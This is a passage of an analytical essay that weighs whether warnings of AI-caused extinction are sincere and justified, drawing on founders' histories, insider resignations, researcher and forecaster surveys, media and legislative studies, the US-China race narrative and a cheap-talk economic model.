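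A critical personal essay by jeanne-s, in *OpenAI policy plan*, states the objection more generally. It says Altman's early pitch to investors and employees was roughly that only somebody concerned enough about safety should build AGI. The essay is weak evidence by itself, but its account of the pitch fits the email about Google. On this view, the founders' fear was useful from the start because it attracted money and talented staff.

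That objection is good in Altman's case but poor in Amodei's, because Amodei had nothing to raise money for in 2013. His belief that AI will be immensely powerful seems to have led him to the companies, rather than the other way round. That belief gives a person reason both to fear AI and to build it, so it isn't surprising that the same few people did both. But once a founder has told investors and staff that the company must exist because of the danger, it becomes awkward to conclude that the danger is small, and a belief that began honestly can outlast the evidence for it.

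The founders also didn't reach their views independently. When Altman published his posts in 2015, he thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, for reading drafts. The founders' early statements are good evidence that the fear is older than the companies, but those statements come from one small circle of people who read each other's work and argued with each other.

### What did the people who left give up?

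Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He said he wanted to speak freely and was getting too old for technical work. Resigning removed a conflict of interest, but he didn't give up very much by leaving, and he doesn't appear to have forfeited any shares. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That is the bottom of the 10 to 50 percent range that Alexander attributes to him.

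Alexander is careless about some details. He writes that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, just after mentioning that Hinton worked at Google. He also quotes Bengio as having "regretted his life's work", which looks like a mix-up with Hinton, who told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his. The BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is the better example of an independent expert.

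Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk. When he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a promise not to criticise it, and he stood to lose shares he had already earned if he refused. Alexander values the shares at $2 million. The *New York Times* put them at about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned. He refused. After the terms became public and caused an outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he did not lose his. But he expected to lose them when he refused, and that is what matters in judging his sincerity.

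Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his equity would have vested, Constantin reports. Alexander writes that he was "likely giving up millions of dollars". That is a guess, though a plausible one for a researcher at a company that went public at $1.5 trillion ten weeks later. Equity usually vests in instalments, so the total also depends on how long Coxon would otherwise have stayed. The timing is better evidence of his motives than the sum, because if he had wanted money, he could have waited two months, collected some shares and then given the same warning.

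The estimates of Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that researches alignment, show how such figures can mislead. Alexander quotes him as giving a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. When Christiano set out his views more carefully in 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. His "doom" therefore includes much besides an AI takeover. In September 2026 he called a narrower risk meaningful, that of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

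Some of the people who stayed say they would give up money too. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, posted that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that the fear was not clever marketing. Such a promise requires no sacrifice until somebody can take it up, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still feel that way when Anthropic sold its shares. The spread of the replies to Coxon is more informative. Anna Wang, who moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, called the worry common among peers, and Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, said many researchers there shared it.

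People who issue warnings can be rewarded in other ways. Coxon went from obscurity to appearing on CNN in a day. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that depends on donations, and *Time* named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote a bestseller called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Money is a poor explanation for the resignations, since few nonprofits can match the pay at a frontier AI company. Attention and standing are better explanations and hard to rule out, especially for somebody who has spent years warning and would look foolish for changing their mind. But sceptics have written books too, including Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*.

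A bigger problem is that researchers who think the danger is exaggerated have no reason to resign in protest. Public resignations can show that some insiders are frightened enough to give something up, but not how common their view is.

### Asking thousands of researchers

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. Each participant saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, for which they were told to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people.

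| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

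The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Between 41 and 51 percent of participants put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more, depending on the question, and 38 percent gave an answer that high on the broader question. Most participants (68 percent) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of something extremely bad at 5 percent or more.

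So the worry is not confined to a few executives, but it is much less clear what the numbers mean. Respondents asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction by AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more likely. In the same survey, the forecast date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the date for an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

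In a separate study, college graduates who were first shown the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, gave estimates of extinction by AI nearly a million times lower than those who weren't. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who meant a tiny probability would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5, and that many participants gave figures far above 5. She also concedes that the survey's phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" leaves it unclear how many participants had literal extinction in mind. Newspapers that reported a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the researchers had.

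### Who chose to answer?

Since 85 percent of the people invited did not take part, the results could be badly off if worried researchers were more likely to answer. This kind of bias is a real risk, because people who turn up to hear about a danger tend to believe in it. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience almost the same question, the median answer was around 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

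Several researchers whom Grace invited to take the survey criticized it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined, saying in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she does most unsolicited requests for work, and suspected that people who answer such emails are more junior. Critics also object that AI Impacts has received support from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction by AI very seriously.

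Grace had tried to prevent this kind of bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", participants received about $50, and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Her best reply is that participants who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. These people can't have joined because of a passion for AI safety.

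This removes the suspicion that campaigners produced the headline figure, but it also makes the figure less impressive. If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, that answer may be what researchers write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. Dietterich doubted that most participants were doing a careful risk analysis, and I think he was right. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers don't regard extinction as absurd, but poor evidence that the chance is 5 percent rather than 1 or 20.

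Alexander relies on the next survey in the series, from 2024. He reports that 1,580 researchers took part, mostly academics with no company affiliation. According to him, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. These results are close to those of 2023, when 70 percent wanted this. But in 2023 more than half of respondents gave 10 percent or more on only one of the four questions, and Alexander doesn't say which question his figure comes from.

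Alexander adds that the numbers would probably be higher now. The survey series gives little support for that. Between 2022 and 2023, participants moved their forecast for machines outperforming people at every task 13 years closer, but their median answers about extinction stayed the same, and on the broader question the share giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. But *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35 percent of Grace's participants thought slower progress would be best for humanity, and 38 percent wanted faster progress. Two surveys with different questions and participants can't establish a trend, but the difference is in the direction Alexander expects.

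### Researchers with other worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey from the summer of 2024. The team invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of the written answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In answer to a separate question, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

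O'Donovan and colleagues think that Grace's approach produces the alarm it measures, because it treats researchers as prophets and asks them to put a number on a catastrophe that the survey itself suggests. Grace thinks their survey is less reliable than hers. She puts its response rate at 4 percent, while they report 7.6 percent. Both figures are consistent with the team's published numbers, since about 7.6 percent of the people invited started the survey and about 4.3 percent gave answers that the team used. Either way, the response rate was lower than in Grace's survey, and the invitations were only in English.

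The low figure for existential risk, 3 percent, depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1 percent) were counted separately. Adding them to existential risk gives at most 12 percent, about the same as malicious use. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure is incomplete. But combining related categories would also raise the total for bad or careless use by people, which nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned in some form.

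The two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction some day and still worry most about faked videos, which are already here. But someone who firmly believed there was a 10 percent chance that everyone would die would probably mention it when asked for their greatest worry. The most likely explanation is that many researchers acknowledge the possibility when somebody raises it but seldom think about it otherwise. That is much weaker than the fear Coxon and Hubinger describe, and it counts against Alexander's phrase "just as concerned".

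### Forecasters and officials

Professional forecasters and people who work in security have less to gain from AI than AI researchers do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, surveyed in May and June 2026. The survey asked about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The question covers disasters well short of extinction but leaves out a peaceful loss of control, so the answers aren't directly comparable with Grace's.

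| AI kills more than 10% of people | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' median answers. "Slow" means that by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The fivefold difference by 2100 is directly relevant to the claim about a race, because optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the experts weren't predicting the effects of a race, and more capable AI could make the world more dangerous even if nobody had hurried to build it.

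Superforecasters have been much less worried than AI experts about extinction. In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent among the experts, and months of argument barely changed either group's estimates. This is probably the best evidence that well-informed people with nothing to sell can find the warnings greatly exaggerated. But Todd found that superforecasters have badly underestimated AI's progress. They were also more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. In the 2026 panel, they gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the public.

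National-security professionals seem even more worried. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey in which 61 percent of respondents thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the most they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They answered before the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of them presumably want their country to win the race, so their answers are harder to attribute to self-interest.

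### Are insiders more frightened than outsiders?

Alexander's claim about outsiders is partly right. AI Impacts reports that in Grace's 2023 survey, university and industry researchers both gave median estimates of at least 5 percent. In the London survey, the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in both groups. Working for a company does not seem to make a typical AI researcher more likely to warn of extinction.

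But "industry" includes thousands of people who improve search engines and recommend films. Staff at frontier AI companies may be different. In the late summer of 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from those companies and from universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is also well above Grace's median of 5 percent with no time limit.

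A critic could say that company staff believe in explosive growth because their shares would be worth a fortune if it happened. They might also believe in it because they work with more advanced models than outsiders can see, or because people who already expected it were more likely to apply for the job. All three explanations predict the same gap between insiders and academics. Telling them apart would require following researchers as they joined or left these companies and checking whether their estimates changed.

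Yann LeCun is the most prominent dissenter. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. In fairness, the test Alexander applies to Amodei should apply to LeCun too, and LeCun passes it because he dismissed the danger long before he founded that company. He was then working for Meta, which had its own reasons to prefer his view, but he rejects the warnings because of a technical belief he has defended for years, that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence.

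So many outsiders share the fear of catastrophe that AI companies are very unlikely to have invented it. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because they have mostly read the same arguments and none of them has seen a superintelligence. Many AI researchers were wrong by decades about AI's progress in mathematics, and it is harder to predict how a system far more capable than people would behave. Hinton and LeCun know the technology about equally well, and at least one of them is badly wrong about it.

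## Does talk of extinction hide present harms or speed up the race?

A warning can do harm even if the speaker is sincere and the danger is real. People who hear about extinction might pay less attention to the harm AI is doing now. Governments and investors might also conclude that AI is all-powerful and rush to get it first. Both criticisms are about the effects of warnings, so they apply to a professor with nothing to sell as much as to the head of an AI company.

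### The harms that critics have in mind

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on the day AI shares fell in September 2026, Lennard (2026) argued that, whatever the executives' beliefs or motives, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address" the known harms of AI, such as data centres and AI weapons. She also found the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

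The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender had made a similar argument in 2023 in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They cite wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They also describe wage theft through software that manages staff, contractors doing traumatic data-labelling work for low pay, and employers laying people off and then rehiring them for less to correct AI's mistakes. In their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna treat people who dread superintelligence and people who long for it as believers in the same exaggeration, a view close to Vinsel's idea of criti-hype.

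People who fear extinction needn't deny any of these harms. The dispute is about whether their warnings draw public concern, news coverage, research money or legislators' time away from efforts to deal with them. Each possibility can be checked separately.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the public's concern in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

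Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

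The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28† | not asked | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18† | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
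| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A dagger marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the adjustment a few results would probably have looked significant by chance.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. In the first experiment they also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The one result in the critics' favour is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. After adjustment, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third experiment, which was larger and asked each participant about every harm instead of just one, found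 no such fall. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology, has said publicly that he was wrong about distraction, though he changed his mind more than a year before this paper came out. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that quotes him, calls the finding "rather definitive". That description applies at most to what individuals think soon after reading the news.

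Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate extinction as more worrying without lowering their ratings of anything else, but a committee that spends a month on one bill can't spend the same month on another. Participants also read the headlines once, whereas legislators and funders have heard these warnings for years, often from people they know. The researchers also collected rankings and petition signatures, which are closer to a real choice, but their main test of distraction uses the ratings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that people who discuss long-term risks don't necessarily become less alert to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effect of such warnings on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

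Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract it from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and found that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think campaigns built around extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They wrote this before Coxon's resignation made headlines.

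### What newspapers cover

Talk of extinction does not seem to be crowding other harms out of the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7 percent mentioned existential risk. About half covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third covered legal harms and violations of rights. Discrimination alone appeared in 13 percent.

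The evidence better supports Lennard's complaint about data centres. Fewer than 2 percent of the articles mentioned environmental harm, and existential risk received nearly four times as much coverage. Right-leaning outlets reported the most on existential risk (9.1 percent) and the least on the environment (0.7 percent). We would expect this pattern if existential risk displaced environmental coverage, but those outlets may have little interest in environmental stories of any kind.

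A second study by the same team suggests the opposite. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning American outlets focused on mass harm or extinction in their articles on AI safety. These outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more than left-leaning ones did (36 percent of articles against 25), but that coverage was often about bias against conservatives, which is not what Bender and Hanna have in mind.

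Both studies used an AI model to sort the articles and counted an article that mentions extinction in passing the same as one devoted to it. They also cover articles only up to October 2024, so they can't show whether the headlines of September 2026 displaced front-page coverage of data centres.

### Research and money

The fear of extinction has accompanied a change in research priorities. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts papers accepted at leading AI and AI ethics conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Papers on AI ethics rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total.

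The share for ethics hardly changed, so safety must have gained its share from other AI research. But almost none of the new attention reached the people Hanna and Bender worry about. The number of ethics papers on race rose only from 17 to 69, and the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research had just 30 of them among 3,307 papers on safety or ethics. Without the warnings, some of the new safety researchers might have studied discrimination instead, or worked on making models more capable.

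AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who writes papers with whom and finds that more than 80 percent of collaborations stay within one field. That makes it less likely that the safety field grew by recruiting ethicists, though the two fields may still compete for grants.

Critics have a stronger case about money. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and argues that treating superintelligence as destiny puts it ahead of democracy, the environment and corporate accountability. Funding has grown quickly since. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the grant-making group Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024, and the total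 on its website then rose from $89 million to $266 million in about six months.

Work on present harms has large donors too. Ten foundations have promised $500 million over five years for work on labour, democracy, education and similar concerns, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That is about $100 million a year, which is less than Longview's total grew in half a year.

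A funding gap between work on extinction risk and work on present harms doesn't show that one took money from the other. Open Philanthropy was set up partly to prevent global catastrophes. If its donors hadn't funded work on AI risk, they would probably have put the money into pandemics before wage theft. Government research budgets would be a better test, because a government grant for alignment research can replace a grant for something else.

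### What legislators do

Bender and Hanna feared that talk of extinction would capture regulators' attention. American states have passed most of the country's AI laws, and very few of those laws concern catastrophe. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 AI laws enacted in 2025. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes, one of the harms Bender and Hanna name, and two dealt with the safety of frontier models.

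The next year was similar. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 state AI laws passed by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. States also passed 28 laws on data centres, many of which gave states more control over how the centres are built and run. Only Illinois was about to join California and New York in regulating frontier models.

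One important protection did fail. Babwah Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, with Colorado greatly narrowing the law it passed in 2024. The extinction warnings probably did not cause this. President Trump, who considers them a hoax, had criticised Colorado's law by name in his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

The promised benefits of AI may distract from its present harms more than its imagined dangers do. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy discussions, finds that states treat the risks in far less depth than the benefits. Of the discussions of government services, for example, 83 percent covered benefits and 58 percent covered harms.

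The federal record is more mixed. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises President Biden's 2023 order on AI for mentioning civil rights and labour but being most forceful on other subjects. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but gave workers nothing as firm. Narayanan draws the opposite lesson from the order. He thinks campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since then, though they are generally unwilling to work together. Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so both groups lost what they had gained from it.

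Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report the criticism that California's SB 1047 steered American debate towards speculative threats. The bill drew a lot of attention in 2024 but gave no protection, because the governor vetoed it. But the number of state AI laws, most of them on present harms, still rose from 99 that year to 144 the next. These counts can't settle Lennard's complaint about AI weapons, because states don't regulate the Pentagon.

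The same remedy can also address both sets of worries. Limiting data centres would reduce the demand for electricity and water that local residents complain about, and would also slow the race. In 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill to temporarily halt new data centres, which was still awaiting the governor's decision in July.

### Companies founded out of fear

The other criticism is that the warnings speed up the race. The best evidence is that several AI companies began because someone feared what an existing one would do.

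Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Hassabis had met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The following year Altman sent Musk the email about someone other than Google getting there first, in which he also asked whether his firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". According to the founders' emails from 2017, Musk feared that Hassabis in particular could become a dictator through AGI.

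In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. But its founders had already added to the competition by creating a rival to Google.

Anthropic repeated the pattern. Researchers alarmed by the pace of OpenAI's progress left and founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They argued that safety research needs the most capable models, so people who care about safety have to build them. At first they tried not to speed up the race, and when they had a version of their chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, they kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Anthropic released Claude the following March, and by 2026 Anthropic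 was leading the race. Musk announced his own AI company in July 2023, four months after he signed the letter calling for a pause.

In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", adding that he had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This fits the history, and Altman was well placed to know why he started OpenAI, though he may have enjoyed saying it about someone who wants AGI development stopped.

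This is strong evidence that fear helped create the companies, but weaker evidence that it brought AGI closer. Google researchers invented the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google also had an unreleased chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, and hurried to release it to the public afterwards. OpenAI therefore seems to have sped up at least the release of chatbots. A start-up founded purely for profit could have done the same, though in 2015 few investors would have backed one whose aim was AGI.

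"This could kill everyone" leads to "so I should build it first" only if somebody will build it anyway and the speaker would be more careful. The founders added those two assumptions to the warnings. Yudkowsky, who accepted the warning, rejected the conclusion. The founders' confidence in themselves is at least as much to blame for speeding up the race as the warnings are. In Tan's model, that confidence gives the most frightened developer the strongest reason to hurry.

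### How the race with China became a story

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Such talk could make rivals less willing to speak with each other and start a real race in which developers neglected safety. They recommended describing AI as a shared project instead.

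Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces, he argues that the supposed contest between the United States and China to dominate the world through AI began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies, and that many who promote the idea of a race with China stand to gain from investment or looser rules. In April 2026 he and three others, including the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, published a paper on technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Liu's article in Transformer draws on that paper.

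Talk of an AI race with China spread after China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. Scale AI and Palantir pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts.

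Liu finds little evidence of the race in China's own plans. The government's main AI strategy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious attempt would require. China could be hiding such a project, but that is less likely because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, other governments would notice the buildings and electricity use.

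Most of the people who spread this story weren't warning of extinction. Zuckerberg wanted to avoid regulation, and Andreessen, who mocks the fear of extinction, calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) notes that the call to beat China comes largely from inside the industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to American values and that several senators then did the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the race to justify giving up regulation. Andreessen's firm, for example, paid for a campaign website that said SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In Washington, then, companies often talked of a race in order to defeat the rules that people who feared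 extinction wanted.

People who feared extinction did contribute one important idea, that whoever builds AGI first will gain a permanent advantage. Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book, and Liu reports that the idea became popular among policymakers under President Biden. She traces it partly to research centres that Open Philanthropy funded, and to Amodei and Aschenbrenner. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so she had no obvious reason to embarrass it, which makes her account more credible.

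The Biden administration acted on this fear by restricting China's access to advanced chips. That slows one side, so the policy doesn't simply speed up the race. But talk of a race can also make a real one more likely. When the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said it had become very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

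### Would the money have come anyway?

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about AGI as a tool of global dominance are used to justify aggressive investment. Its example is Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that Trump endorsed. One could reply that investors and governments responded to what AI could do, and would have spent the money even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

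The reply that warnings of extinction didn't drive investment is probably right about the last few years. Spending took off after ChatGPT gave companies a product to sell, and Meta has spent heavily even though its leaders mostly dismiss the danger. The reply is less convincing about the years before 2019, when companies had little to sell and founders had to persuade people with an idea of what AI might become.

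The reply is also weaker when applied to governments. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so officials were acting largely on forecasts. But the Trump administration shows that a government can race without believing the forecasts. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", yet the administration still wants to win. Winning now means getting the world to use American technology, a goal that makes sense even without any belief in superintelligence.

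If warnings drive investment independently of capabilities, spending plans should grow after prominent warnings even when no new model has appeared, and companies with frightened leaders should raise money on better terms than equally capable companies with optimistic leaders. Records of private meetings would be more useful evidence. The official who heard Altman's pitch in 2017 wasn't persuaded, but nobody has systematically asked the officials who wrote the chip controls, or the people who financed DeepMind and OpenAI, what persuaded them.

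Researchers could also repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with legislative staff. Some would read a warning of extinction, others would see a demonstration of a new model, and a control group would get neither. Each person would then divide a fixed budget among military AI, safety research, and enforcement against discrimination and wage theft. If the warning moved money away from enforcement, that would support Lennard, and if it moved money towards military AI, it would support Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that a story can start a race.

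## How much should a warning count when the speaker may profit, and how have observers judged?

If a company that sells water filters tells a town that its well contains lead, the company's wish to sell filters has no effect on the water. Concluding that the well must be clean because the company would profit from a scare would be an example of the *genetic fallacy*, rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The town can settle the matter by testing the water.

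A speaker's motives matter a good deal for *testimony*, which people accept because they trust the speaker, and very little for an argument they can check themselves. If nobody can test the water, for example, residents have only the company's word, and it makes sense to trust that less than the word of a chemist with nothing to sell.

Warnings about AI usually contain both argument and testimony. Amodei gives reasons for thinking that recursive self-improvement leaves too little time for safety work, and a reader can judge those reasons without knowing who has a financial stake in Anthropic. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is mostly testimony. Many readers can't judge the technical arguments, so they have to decide whom to believe on those as well.

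### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and listeners can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different outcome.

Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 100. An executive knows the number, while the public considers every value equally likely. The public wants its precautions to match the danger, but the executive wants the public to react as if the danger were 10 points higher, perhaps because alarm increases sales. The executive can't credibly announce the exact number. The public would expect an exaggeration and subtract it, and the executive would then exaggerate more.

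The executive can credibly say only whether the danger is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). The public assumes an average danger of 15 when it hears "low" and 65 when it hears "high". If the danger is 30, the executive wants the public to react as if it were 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. If the danger is lower, the reaction to "low" is closer to what the executive wants than the reaction to "high", so the executive tells the truth. If the executive wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the public could learn nothing from what the executive said.

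A speaker who may profit can therefore convey information, but only roughly. "High" covers everything from 30 to 100, while "low" covers only values below 30, so someone who gains from alarm is more informative when saying "low".

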